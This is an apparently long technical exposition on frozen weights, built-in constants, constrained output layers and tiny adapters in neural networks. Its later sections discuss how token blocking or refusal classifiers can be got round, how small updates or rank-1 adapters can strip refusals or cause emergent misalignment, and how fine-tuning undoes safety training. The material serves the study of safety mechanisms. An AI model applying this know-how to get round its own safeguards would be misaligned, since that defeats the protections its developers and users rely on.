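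The protection also depends on the data. The ReLU with a weight of 2 and an offset of −3 is dead for inputs between 0 and 1, but an input of 2 gives a sum of 1, and the unit trains again. Changes in earlier layers can also reactivate the unit by altering its inputs. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) works through a two-unit network in which an inactive ReLU becomes active again, and concludes that ReLUs rarely stay dead throughout training. However, *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) reports experiments on an image network in which over 90% of the units that were inactive at some point were dead at the end.

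With SGD and momentum, that share was only about 75%, so the optimiser matters too. Most of those revivals came when the learning rate dropped, and most of the revived units soon died again. Weight decay can also revive a unit. For example, a ReLU with a weight of −4, an offset of 1 and inputs between 0.5 and 1 has a sum of at most −1, so it outputs zero. Developers often apply decay to weights but not to offsets. In that case, with a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the weight shrinks to −2 after about 6,900 steps, and from then on the unit responds to the smallest inputs. Adam can switch a unit on or off abruptly, because each step moves every weight by up to about the learning rate. In Norton's agents, each unit had 3,136 inputs and the learning rate was 0.00025, so if the inputs were around 1, a single step could shift a unit's sum by almost 0.8.

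Products of zeros depend on how the developer writes the function. The network w1·w2·w3·x can compute nothing that v·x can't, but v gets a gradient even at zero. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2024), in *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*, proved that adding a fixed random constant to every weight, together with weight decay, removes a broad class of these traps. If each constant is 0.1, the example becomes

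f = (w1 + 0.1)·(w2 + 0.1)·(w3 + 0.1)·x

At w1 = w2 = w3 = 0, with x = 1 and a target of 3, each weight now has a gradient of about −0.03 instead of 0.

Anyone who controls training can also end the protection on purpose. Joudaki and colleagues found that, in a simple network, adding noise 1% as large as the gradient for a single step was enough to make cloned units start drifting apart. A dead ReLU may need a larger change. If its sum never rises above −1, for example, raising its offset by only 0.5 leaves it dead. Reinitialising units avoids this problem. Joudaki and colleagues trained a network with plain gradient descent until its error was rising, and the error fell again after they switched to continual backpropagation, which periodically gives little-used units new random weights. A penalty on the weights can also work, because it supplies a gradient where the task doesn't. *Preserving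 Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) reports that such penalties slowed or reversed the build-up of dormant units.

Evolutionary methods don't need a gradient. They try out randomly altered copies of a network and build on those that do best, so they can change any weight. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) compared two such methods with PPO, a standard gradient-based method, on series of control tasks and games. The share of dormant units kept rising under PPO as the tasks changed, but stayed level under evolution. One of the evolutionary methods, a genetic algorithm, learned new tasks better than all the other methods in 10 of 18 settings, although it forgot more than the other evolutionary method.

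Freezing one parameter can make an accidental zero gradient in others permanent. Sparse autoencoders are networks that rewrite a language model's internal values as a sum of a few learned features, and some features die early in training. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), features with a dead ReLU could revive only when an offset changed, so they stayed dead when the offset was frozen.

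## Constants and guarantees built into the architecture

A developer who never wants to train a number can write it into the network's code instead of storing it as a weight. For example, the two-weight network f(x) = w2·w1·x with w1 frozen at 2 can be written as f(x) = w2·2·x. Both versions give the same output for every input, and w2 trains the same way in both. The difference is that changing the 2 requires editing a stored weight in the first version and the code in the second.

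### A frozen weight and a constant

In PyTorch, a frozen weight is still a parameter. The weight file contains its value but not its `requires_grad` flag. The flag is `True` by default, and ordinary training scripts give every parameter to the optimiser, so someone who loads the file into the same model and runs such a script will train the frozen weight.

A developer can avoid this by storing the number as a buffer, which PyTorch's *Buffer* describes as a tensor that belongs to the model but isn't one of its parameters. A user in the forum thread *What is the difference between `register_buffer` and `register_parameter` of `nn.Module`* noticed that the code for Mask R-CNN, an image model, fixes the scales and offsets of its batch-normalisation layers this way. The weight file includes buffers by default. If the developer sets `persistent=False`, the file omits them, and the code has to recreate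 the values each time it builds the model.

| How the developer stores the number | In the weight file? | Does an ordinary training script train it? | What someone edits to change it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen weight | Yes | Yes, unless the script freezes it again | The training script or the file |
| Buffer | Yes | No | The file or the code |
| Buffer with `persistent=False` | No | No | The code |
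| Number written in the code | No | No | The code |

A constant is therefore safe from accidental training, but anyone with the code can still change it or turn it into a trainable weight. (Constants etched into a chip are harder to change, but that protection comes from the hardware.)

### How fixed parts compare with learned ones

Transformers need a way to represent the order of the tokens in a text. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani and colleagues (2017) added fixed sine and cosine values, different for each position, to each token's list of numbers. When they replaced these constants with trainable numbers, the quality of English-to-German translations hardly changed. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, was 25.8 with the fixed values and 25.7 with the learned ones. They kept the fixed version because it might also work on texts longer than those in training.

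Many current language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE) instead. Before comparing two tokens, RoPE splits each token's list of numbers into pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair rotates at its own speed, normally set by a fixed formula. In *LeRoPE*, Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) made these speeds trainable in models with 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters, which added only 32 parameters. The learned speeds worked slightly better at every size. At the largest size, a model with the usual fixed speeds would need 3.4% more computation to match them.

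They also trained a new 217-million-parameter model with its speeds fixed at values learned in an earlier run, and it kept 64% of the improvement. Most of the disadvantage of the usual constants therefore came from their values, and about a third came from keeping them fixed while the other weights trained.

The last layer of a network can also be constant. In an image classifier, this layer multiplies features by a matrix to give each class a score. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2018), in *Fix your classifier*, replaced the matrix with a fixed one whose columns were perpendicular and had length 1. ResNet50 classified 75.3% of ImageNet pictures correctly with either matrix. In ShuffleNet, where the matrix holds more than half of the weights, accuracy fell from 65.9% to 65.4%. Hoffer and his colleagues think this works because the earlier layers learn features that suit the fixed matrix.

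The same idea worked less well for language. Hoffer and colleagues fixed both the input and output word vectors of a small language model, which made up 89% of its weights. Random perpendicular vectors gave poor results, possibly because they treat all words as equally unrelated. Fixed vectors from word2vec, a separate method that gives related words similar vectors, gave a perplexity of 81.2, worse than the 74.1 for learned vectors.

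### Later layers can work around a constant

The filters of an image network are small grids of weights that the network slides across a picture. Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, froze them at their random starting values and trained everything else. On CIFAR-10, some networks lost 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points of accuracy, while others lost at least 16. The networks that did well followed the filters with a trainable 1×1 convolution, which mixes the outputs of different filters at each position.

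Mixing the outputs of filters is equivalent to mixing the filters themselves. Suppose a layer has the fixed filters (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the next layer multiplies their outputs by trainable weights a and b and adds them. The result is the same as applying the single filter (a + b, a − b). With a = b = 0.5 this filter is (1, 0), and other values of a and b can produce any filter of two numbers. The two layers together can therefore learn whatever a trainable filter could, even though the fixed filters never change. In most real networks, nonlinear functions between the layers make the match less exact.

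Gavrikov and Keuper also built 20-layer networks with no nonlinear function between the filters and the mixing step. With 128 times as many random filters as usual, these networks did about as well as an ordinary one. *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) reports a contrasting experiment, in which all filters were random and little besides the final classifier could train. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10:

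| Network | Learned filters | Fixed random filters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One layer of filters and a classifier | 68.1% | 66.5% |
| Two layers of filters and a classifier | 83.3% | 74.6% |
| Three layers of filters and a classifier | 89.3% | 74.8% |
| 20 layers, with mixing of 128 times as many fixed filters | 91.6% | 91.9% |

If only the first layer is fixed, all the later layers can adapt to it. In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (2022), the difference between a frozen and a learned first layer almost disappeared as the networks got deeper. Fixed random projections, which multiply the input by a random matrix, work on the same principle. Hoffer and colleagues cite earlier work that got competitive results on several tasks by combining these projections with a trained layer. Theorists have since proved how much the trainable part of such networks can learn.

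Trainable weights can also remove a useful property of a constant. The dot product of any two position patterns from Vaswani and colleagues depends only on the distance between the positions. But the model multiplies the patterns by two different trainable matrices before comparing them, and *Position Information in Transformers* (2021) points out that this removes the property. Similarly, RoPE's rotation speeds stay fixed throughout training, but *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) reports that trained models use some of them far more than others.

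Hoffer and colleagues scaled each list of features to length 1, which kept every class score between −1 and 1. With 1,000 classes, and leaving aside the offsets, this restriction would keep the probability of the right class below 0.3% even for a perfect match. They therefore added a single trainable number that multiplies all the scores, so that training could undo the restriction.

### Restricting the whole function

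A restriction survives training if it applies to the final output and no trainable weight comes after it. For example, a network could compute

y = 5 + 2·tanh(g(x))

where g is a network of any size. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, y always lies between 3 and 7. If g(x) is 0, y is 5. If g(x) is 3, y is about 6.99, and if g(x) is a million, y is 7 after rounding. The weights of g can take any values without breaking the limits.

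In the first section, the two-weight network learned a target of −3 even though w1 was frozen. If g is that network with both weights free to change, and the target is again −3, training pushes y towards 3 but no lower, because the output can't leave its range.

The 5 and the 2 have to be constants, because training could otherwise move or widen the range. A trainable layer after y could also rescale it. The code has to handle invalid numbers too, because tanh of "not a number" is "not a number". The limits exist only in the code, so someone who has the weights can run them without the tanh.

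The drawback is that the tanh can saturate. The slope of y with respect to g is 2·(1 − tanh²(g)), which is 2 at g = 0 but only about 0.02 at g = 3. When y is near its limits, the network may therefore learn very little from examples that should move y back towards the middle.

### Convolution and symmetry

Some architectures fix how the output responds to certain changes in the input. A convolution applies the same filter at every position, so shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. With a filter (a, b), the input (0, 3, 0, 0) gives (3b, 3a, 0). Moving the 3 one place to the right gives (0, 3b, 3a), whatever values a and b have after training.

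One can write this convolution as an ordinary layer with the following weight matrix:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output 1 | a | b | 0 | 0 |
| Output 2 | 0 | a | b | 0 |
| Output 3 | 0 | 0 | a | b |

The zeros are architectural constants, and the repeated letters are tied weights. An ordinary layer of this size would have 12 independent weights instead of two. The drawback is that the layer can't treat a pattern differently depending on where it appears. The guarantee fails at the edges of an image, where part of a pattern may move out of view. If a layer skips every other position to save computation, the guarantee holds only for shifts by an even number of positions.

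RoPE also has a built-in symmetry. Moving two tokens ten places later adds the same angle to both rotations, so comparing the same two lists of numbers still gives the same score. This remains true when the rotation speeds are trainable, as in Karypis and colleagues' models.

Averaging can give other symmetries to any network. For any function g, the output

y = ½·(g(x) + g(−x))

is the same for x and −x. Similarly, a developer could average a network's outputs for a picture and its mirror image. Each prediction then takes twice the computation, and the network can no longer tell a picture from its mirror image, which would be a problem for reading the letters b and d.

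### Monotonic networks

A lender may want a guarantee that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score. A network is monotonic in an input if raising that input can never lower the output. The simplest way to ensure this is to use activation functions that never decrease and allow only non-negative weights. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) gives a short proof. If the input rises, no unit in the first layer can fall, so no unit in the next layer can fall either, and so on up to the output.

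To keep the weights non-negative during training, a developer can write each one as the square of a trainable number. The two-weight network then becomes f(x) = v2²·v1²·x, which can't slope downwards for any v1 and v2. If the target at x = 1 is −3, the closest output it can give is 0. A drawback of squaring is that a weight that reaches exactly zero gets no gradient, because the slope of v² is zero at v = 0. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) instead uses an exponential, which is always positive. Its networks are monotonic for all parameter values and train with ordinary gradient descent.

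Non-negative weights can rule out more than the developer intended. With ReLUs, such a network can represent only convex functions, whose slope never decreases, so it can't learn that an extra $10,000 of income matters less to someone who already earns a lot. Tanh units avoid this problem, but they saturate easily and limit the output to a fixed range.

Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, found a way around this. Their layer computes

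W⁺·σ(x) + W⁻·σ(−x) + b

where W⁺ contains the positive entries of an ordinary trainable matrix, W⁻ contains the negative ones, and σ is the activation function. With a ReLU and a weight of 2, the layer gives 0 for negative x and 2x for positive x, so its slope increases. With a weight of −2, it gives 2x for negative x and 0 for positive x. This still never falls, but now the slope decreases. They proved that at least four such layers can approximate any monotonic function.

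Compared with the simplest design, which uses non-negative weights and an S-shaped activation function, this one raised accuracy on a heart disease dataset from 89% to 94% and cut the squared error in predicting cars' fuel consumption from 10.31 to 7.34. The improvement on three other datasets was small. All the methods compared guaranteed monotonicity, so the results don't show how much accuracy a developer gives up by requiring it.

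*Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* also discusses penalties for decreasing outputs. These usually apply only at the training examples, so the network may not be monotonic elsewhere. Another approach is to train an unconstrained network and then prove that it is monotonic, but the proof can take a lot of computation. It also covers only the weights the network had at the time, so further training requires a new proof.

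According to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), companies have deployed ranking systems that use a monotonic design based on interpolated look-up tables. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) describes a newer design for safety certification that combines non-negative weights with maximum and minimum operations, which also preserve order.

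### Projecting the output onto an allowed set

A network can also compute any output and then move forbidden outputs to the nearest allowed value. For limits of 3 and 7, an output of 9 becomes 7, an output of 1 becomes 3, and an output of 5 stays as it is. Unlike tanh, this doesn't distort values inside the range. But if the network's own output is 9, a small change to it still gives 7, so the gradient is zero.

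Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, extended this to several outputs and to limits that depend on the input. The allowed outputs y are those for which A(x)·y lies between a lower limit l(x) and an upper limit u(x). The matrix A(x) and the limits come from formulas that the developer supplies. If the network's own output is f, the final layer computes

y = f + A⁺·[ReLU(l − A·f) − ReLU(A·f − u)]

where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A, which converts each violation into a correction to the output. In one of their examples, the first output must be at least x times the second. At x = 1, the forbidden output (3, 5) becomes (4, 4).

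The result provably always satisfies the limits if some allowed output exists and the rows of A are linearly independent, which requires that A have no more rows than there are outputs. The layer also provably doesn't prevent the network from approximating any continuous function that obeys the limits.

In one experiment, Min and Azizan trained networks on 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2 and tested them between −2 and 2. The plain network broke the limits by up to 3.16. Adding a penalty for violations didn't help, probably because it applied only at the training points, and the largest violation was 3.70. HardNet had no violations and less than a tenth of the plain network's squared error.

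They also trained networks to solve optimisation problems with 100 variables and 100 constraints. HardNet satisfied all the constraints and came close to a conventional solver's result (−14.10 against −14.28, where lower is better). It took 7 milliseconds, while the solver took about 1,200, but training it took 1,344 seconds, compared with 78 for a plain network.

HardNet can fail if the rows of A aren't linearly independent. Suppose a single output has to satisfy both y ≤ 7 and 2y ≤ 10, so that A has the rows 1 and 2. If f is 9, it breaks these limits by 2 and 8. The pseudoinverse combines the two violations into a correction of (1·2 + 2·8)/5 = 3.6, which gives y = 5.4. This still breaks the second limit, since 2·5.4 is 10.8. The developer could delete the redundant limit in this example, but that is harder with many limits that change with the input.

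*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) solved this by computing a candidate correction for each group of limits and choosing the nearest candidate that satisfies all the limits. In a simulation where a wheeled robot had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles, HardNet broke 2.6% of the limits and drove into an obstacle, while CAffNet broke none. However, the quantity being minimized, which mainly measured distance from the goal, was on average nearly twice as high for CAffNet as for HardNet. The number of groups can reach 2^m − 1 for m limits, which is more than a million for 20 limits, although a reduced version checks far fewer.

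Training with the layer in place was important. When Zhao and colleagues added it only after training an unconstrained network, the robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached the goal. Researchers still don't fully understand how such layers affect learning. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) notes that they know less about whether training converges to the true solution, especially when the layer changes the network's output a lot.

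For curved limits, there is often no formula that reaches an allowed output in one step. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) approximates such limits with straight ones, corrects the output and repeats. The paper proves that the violations shrink towards zero under certain conditions, but a finite number of steps can leave some behind. In its test, the network planned ten steps of a robot's path, including the commands for speed and turning rate. After 500 corrections per plan, some of these commands still broke their limits by up to 0.01. Clipping or tanh would have kept every command within its limits, but the planned path might then no longer have matched the commands.

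### The limits need a formula

All these guarantees require a property that a developer can write as a formula. A limit on a motor command is easy to write. In Zhao and colleagues' simulation, for example, the speed had to stay between −0.01 and 1 metre per second. Avoiding obstacles was harder, because Zhao and colleagues needed the obstacles' positions and an equation for the robot's motion to work out which commands were safe at each point. A real robot whose wheels slipped could crash even if its commands satisfied every limit. Zhao and colleagues warn that the guarantees cover only the constraints a developer specifies, and don't ensure that those constraints are complete or that the model of the system is accurate.

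A developer can guarantee that a language model never produces a particular token by setting that token's score to minus infinity just before the model chooses the next token. This works whatever the weights are. No similar formula guarantees that the model refuses harmful requests, and a model with a token blocked can still give the same harmful instructions in other words.

The developer could also add a classifier to flag harmful requests, and code that returns a fixed refusal to each flagged request. Training the language model would then not change the response to a flagged request, as long as the classifier and the code stay the same. But the classifier is itself a trained network, and the language model would still receive every harmful request that the classifier missed.

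## How much the remaining weights can learn

A small trainable part can change what a mostly frozen network computes by selecting and recombining what the frozen weights produce. Theorists have proved that wide enough networks with random frozen weights can approximate almost any function. In experiments, training a handful of numbers has changed the answers of language models with billions of frozen weights.

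### Training only the offsets

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units has a million weights but only 1,000 offsets (also called biases), so one might expect the offsets alone to achieve little. Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, studied this case for networks with one hidden layer:

y = Σ_i a_i·φ(w_i·x + b_i)

The weights w_i and a_i into and out of each unit are random and frozen, φ is the activation function, and only the offsets b_i can change. The theorem applies to any continuous function on a compact set, such as all inputs between −1 and 1. For any error ε and failure probability δ above zero, there is a width at which, with probability 1 − δ, some choice of offsets keeps the network within ε of the function on the whole set.

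The proof requires each weight to be drawn independently from a uniform distribution between −R and R. The activation function must be continuous and output exactly 0 below some threshold. It must also allow ordinary, fully trained networks to approximate any continuous function when every weight and offset stays within a limit smaller than R. ReLUs meet these conditions.

In outline, the proof has three steps:

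1. Take a fully trained network that approximates the function well. The classic universal approximation theorem guarantees that one exists.
2. Draw random units until, for every unit in that network, there is a random one with nearly the same weights.
3. Give the matching units the right offsets, and give all the others such negative offsets that they output 0 for every allowed input.

The third step deliberately creates dead units, which stay dead only because the inputs have a limited range.

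The second step can require an enormous number of units. Suppose the weights lie between −1 and 1 and a match has to be within 0.01. Each weight then has a 1 in 100 chance of matching. A unit with one input and one output has two weights, so about one random unit in 10,000 matches. With ten inputs and one output, a unit has eleven weights, and the chance is 1 in 10²². Williams and colleagues therefore treat the theorem as a statement that a solution exists. In their experiments, much smaller networks were enough.

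One of these experiments used a network with 32,000 hidden units and a single set of random weights, and trained a separate set of offsets for each of seven image collections, including clothing and digits in several scripts. The network performed nearly as well as a fully trained network of the same size on most collections, and significantly worse on only one. Full training adjusted about 25 million numbers, compared with 32,000 offsets. The frozen weights were identical for all seven tasks, so inspecting them alone wouldn't reveal which task the network had learned.

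The size of the random weights still mattered. Williams and colleagues also trained the offsets of recurrent networks, which feed their own values back in at each step, to produce a repeating wave. When the frozen recurrent weights were too small, the network reproduced the first peak and then went flat. Fully trained networks with the same number of trainable weights learned the wave even when their weights started that small.

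### Training only the normalisation layers

Normalisation layers also give each unit a trainable scale. Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers*, asked what scales and offsets can achieve together. They treated the mean and variance as constants, so that each layer computes

σ(Γ·W·x + β)

where σ is a ReLU, W is random and frozen, Γ is a diagonal matrix of scales and β holds the offsets.

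Their main theorem covers any target ReLU network with l layers of width d whose weight matrices never make an input longer. The random network has 2l layers, with widths alternating between d² and d, and its weights are drawn independently from a bounded continuous distribution. With probability 1, some choice of scales and offsets makes the two networks give exactly the same output for every input of length at most 1.

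The proof replaces each target matrix W* with two random matrices, W1 and W2. Large offsets after W1 keep every ReLU switched on, so that it acts as a linear function, and the offsets after W2 subtract the constant that this adds. The scales then only have to satisfy

W2·Γ·W1 = W*

This amounts to d² linear equations, one for each entry of W*, with d² unknown scales. Giannou and colleagues proved that these equations have a unique solution with probability 1.

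In the two-weight network with w1 = 2 and w2 = 0.5, for example, a scale of −3 gives a slope of 0.5·(−3)·2 = −3. For inputs between −1 and 1, an offset of 6 keeps the ReLU's input from going negative, so the output is 0.5·(−6x + 6) = −3x + 3. A final offset of −3 leaves −3x.

The theorem doesn't show that training fewer numbers is enough, because the random network needs as many scales as the target layer has weights. If d is 100, each target layer has 10,000 weights, and the random network needs 10,000 scales and 2 million frozen weights to replace it. A second theorem uses a deeper network instead of a wider one. If skip connections bring parts of the input to later layers, the random network can be as narrow as the target, but it needs about d layers for each target layer.

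Neither theorem establishes whether training will find the right values, and Giannou and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to gradient-based training. They cite earlier experiments in which image networks with random weights reached accuracy far above guessing when only their batch-normalisation parameters were trained, with higher accuracy in wider and deeper networks. A language model also has a fixed size and weights that aren't random, so the theorems don't guarantee that training its offsets or scales can produce a particular behaviour. The theorems do show that a network's behaviour can change substantially even if most of its weights stay the same.

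### Thirteen trained numbers

Even the smallest ordinary LoRA adapters for a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters usually have 2 or 3 million trainable weights. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, a 2026 survey, reports that such minimal adapters can match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores for its own answers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further with a method called TinyLoRA:

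1. Split each frozen weight matrix W into a sum of simple matrices, each of which responds to one pattern in the input and produces one pattern in the output. This is the singular value decomposition. Keep the two strongest parts, written U·Σ·Vᵀ.
2. Insert a 2 × 2 matrix R that rescales and mixes these patterns, so that the layer uses W' = W + U·Σ·R·Vᵀ.
3. Build R from fixed random matrices as R = v1·P1 + … + vu·Pu. Only the numbers v1 to vu are trainable.
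4. Share these numbers among several weight matrices.

Suppose, for simplicity, that R is a single number and P is 0.5 for one weight matrix and −1 for another. Raising a shared v from 0 to 0.1 strengthens the first matrix's main pattern by 5% and weakens the second's by 10%. So one trained number can adjust many matrices at once, but only in proportions that the random numbers fix in advance.

TinyLoRA adapts 196 matrices in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, seven in each of 28 layers. Sharing one number among every 16 matrices gives 13 numbers, which is probably how Morris and colleagues arrived at that figure. The numbers take up 26 bytes at two bytes each, but merging the adapter would change entries throughout all 196 matrices.

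Morris and colleagues trained these numbers on GSM8K with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The model wrote four solutions to each problem and got a reward for each correct final answer. Training then made the solutions that scored above the average of the four more likely. For comparison, they also used supervised training, which makes every token of a given solution more likely.

| Trained numbers | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
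| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Morris and colleagues' proposed explanation is that supervised training has to fit the wording of each solution as well as the method, and 13 numbers are too few to capture the wording. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per solution, and differences in wording that don't affect the reward average out. They present this as a hypothesis and note that supervised training might behave differently on the model's own solutions, since the two methods also differ in whose text the model learns from.

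### How much of the score came from training

The paper's text gives the untrained model's score as 76%, which would make the gain 15 percentage points. But its table of results for harder problems lists GSM8K scores of 88.2% for the untrained model and 91.8% with 13 trained numbers, a gain of only 3.6 points.

Even 88.2% is probably too low for this model. Morris and colleagues took the table's untrained and fully trained rows from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which trained base models, which have not had instruction training. The developer's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 91.6% for the untrained Instruct model. In *How Low Can You Go* (2026), Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues measured 91.7% for the Instruct model and 88.0% for the base model.

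The 76% is harder to explain. It may be a mix-up, since it matches the table's score for a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model before training. It could also come from a different prompt or a stricter way of checking answers, in which case training may have taught the model mainly to present its answers in the accepted form.

The next table compares results on GSM8K and five harder collections. The first four score columns come from Morris and colleagues. The last column gives Kulkarni and colleagues' results for the untrained Instruct model when it always chooses the most probable next token.

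| Test | Listed as untrained | 13 numbers | 196 numbers | All weights | Untrained Instruct, separate test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 88.2% | 91.8% | 92.2% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| MATH-500 | 64.6% | 74.6% | 76.6% | 78.2% | 75.4% |
| Minerva Math | 25.7% | 27.1% | 37.1% | 38.6% | 41.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1% | 36.3% | 38.8% | 40.4% | 36.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3% | 16.0% | 16.7% | 20.0% | 13.3% |
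| AMC 2023 | 30.0% | 54.5% | 57.5% | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| Average | 40.3% | 50.1% | 53.2% | 55.2% | 51.4% |

Training 196 numbers gave 87% of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion weights, measured from the first column. Training 13 numbers gave no improvement over the last column. The two teams used different limits on answer length, among other things, so a gap of one or two points means little. Still, most of the apparent gain from training 13 numbers is probably the difference between the base model and the Instruct model.

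Kulkarni and colleagues also retrained ten models with a version of TinyLoRA in which all matrices share the same trainable numbers. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training up to four numbers with GRPO changed the accuracy of randomly sampled answers by less than one percentage point on both GSM8K and MATH-500.

The base model gives better evidence that a few numbers can matter. Training four numbers on the MATH collection raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 43.5% to 51.0% when it sampled its answers, but accuracy stayed at about 64% when it always chose the most probable token. On GSM8K, accuracy rose by 8.4 points with sampling and fell by 1.1 points without it. The four numbers seem mainly to have made the model give its most likely answers more consistently. With 16 numbers, accuracy on MATH-500 rose without sampling too, by 4.6 points.

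Training up to four numbers had little effect on other model families. It changed the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B on the two main tests by at most 1.9 points. A much larger LoRA adapter raised the GSM8K scores of the Llama and Mistral models by about 19 points, so these models could evidently improve, but not in the few random directions that TinyLoRA made available. Morris and colleagues also found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models. They mention that Qwen's original training may have included similar problems.

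### Releasing abilities that are already there

Morris and colleagues suggest that the frozen weights already contained the knowledge needed for GSM8K, and that training changed only the style of the answers, for example by making them longer. The size of the update supports this, since 26 bytes can store only 26 letters of plain text, which is far too little to teach a model arithmetic from scratch.

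The base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B often got stuck repeating itself on GSM8K when it always chose the most probable token. Kulkarni and colleagues tried different values for two numbers, without using gradients, and raised accuracy by 27.3 points from 41.5%. Part of this gain came from stopping the repetition, which released ability the model already had.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much information a model still needs for a task. It defines the task's complexity, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score with access to the model's weights. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or an adapter, and these count towards its length. Nobody can compute this minimum exactly, but the length of any program that reaches the score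 is an upper limit.

A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, was enough to bring the pretrained model Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. None of the three pretrained models tested scored above 29.6% without such a program. Olmo3-7B reached 67.6% after pretraining, but with random weights it scored no higher than 1.1% at any program size tested. The theorems about random networks guarantee that good offsets or scales exist if the network is wide enough, whereas here pretraining supplied most of what the task needed.

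Critics of the idea that fine-tuning is superficial object that training on a few examples rarely reaches the best possible score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the amount of information needed depends on the target score. Their own results are consistent with both views. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% with a program of about 151 kB, and much larger programs hardly improved on that. But the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6 GB, roughly the size of the whole model at 16 bits per weight.

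Pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 600 kB to reach its best maths score. After post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, programs longer than about 1 kB brought little further improvement. The post-training data included GSM8K's training problems, which may explain part of this difference.

A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may still have the knowledge needed to answer them. Freezing most of its weights limits how much new information training can add, but this may give little protection, because a small update could be enough to make the model use what it already knows. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest applying their measure to released models, by measuring how much shorter the program needed for a dangerous task becomes with access to the model.

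### Adapters of rank one

Small adapters can also change a model's behavior across many subjects. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated topics too. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Turner and colleagues (2025) provided five datasets that can cause this effect and a way to produce it with a rank-1 adapter.

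With rank 1, LoRA's two matrices shrink to a single column b and a single row a. The adapter adds

s·(a·x)·b

to the layer's output, where s is a constant. Whatever the input x, the output can move only along the direction b, and a determines how far. For a square weight matrix with 5,000 rows, the adapter has 10,000 trainable numbers. In a model with 14 billion weights, that is about one for every 1.4 million. If later layers respond to the direction b in many different contexts, this one change can affect answers on many subjects.

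Training only a few numbers can still change the model a lot. *An Emergent Mirage* fine-tunes Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a single rank-1 adapter and, separately, with rank-32 adapters throughout the model. LoRA usually sets s to a chosen number α divided by the rank, so s is 256 for the rank-1 adapter (α = 256) and 2 for the rank-32 adapters (α = 64).

*An Emergent Mirage* questions whether the effect is robust and tests it over three consecutive rounds of fine-tuning on financial advice. A rank-1 adapter shows how a narrow change could spread, but the change may not spread in every model or training run.

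*Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to adjust how high a robot holds an object while carrying it. The robot's 7-billion-parameter control model stays frozen, and the TinyLoRA adapter has between a handful and a few hundred trainable parameters.

### Prompts

A prompt can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights, because it changes the input. In the two-weight network with w1 = 2 and w2 = 0.5, adding a constant p to the input x gives an output of x + p. For x = 1, the output is 3 when p = 2 and −3 when p = −4. Training reached these same two targets earlier by changing w2.

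In a language model, the prompt is a series of extra tokens that the attention layers combine with the user's request, so putting an instruction before the request can change the answer. Most of the shortest programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found contained written prompts with a few worked examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task. Longer programs that used training data or adapters generally did better.

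A developer can also train a prompt. Training adjusts the lists of numbers that the model receives in place of the first few tokens, and these lists don't have to correspond to words. Gradients reach them through the frozen weights. If the model uses 4,096 numbers per token, a learned prompt of 20 tokens has 81,920 trainable numbers.

Williams and colleagues connect their theorem to such prompts, since an offset is equivalent to a constant input. The comparison is loose because their proof sets each unit's offset separately, whereas a prompt affects all units through the same few tokens. The theorem therefore doesn't show that prompts can produce arbitrary behavior in a language model.

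Training a prompt with gradients also normally requires the model's weights or a service that computes the gradients, while writing a prompt requires only the ability to send the model text.

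## Experiments that froze safety-related weights

Fine-tuning can make a chat model stop refusing harmful requests. Experiments that tried to prevent this by freezing the weights behind the refusals seem to contradict each other. In one experiment, freezing two-thirds of the model's weights hardly helped, but in another, freezing a similar share prevented most of the damage. Much of the difference seems to depend on how much damage the training would have done without freezing and on whether the training data were harmful.

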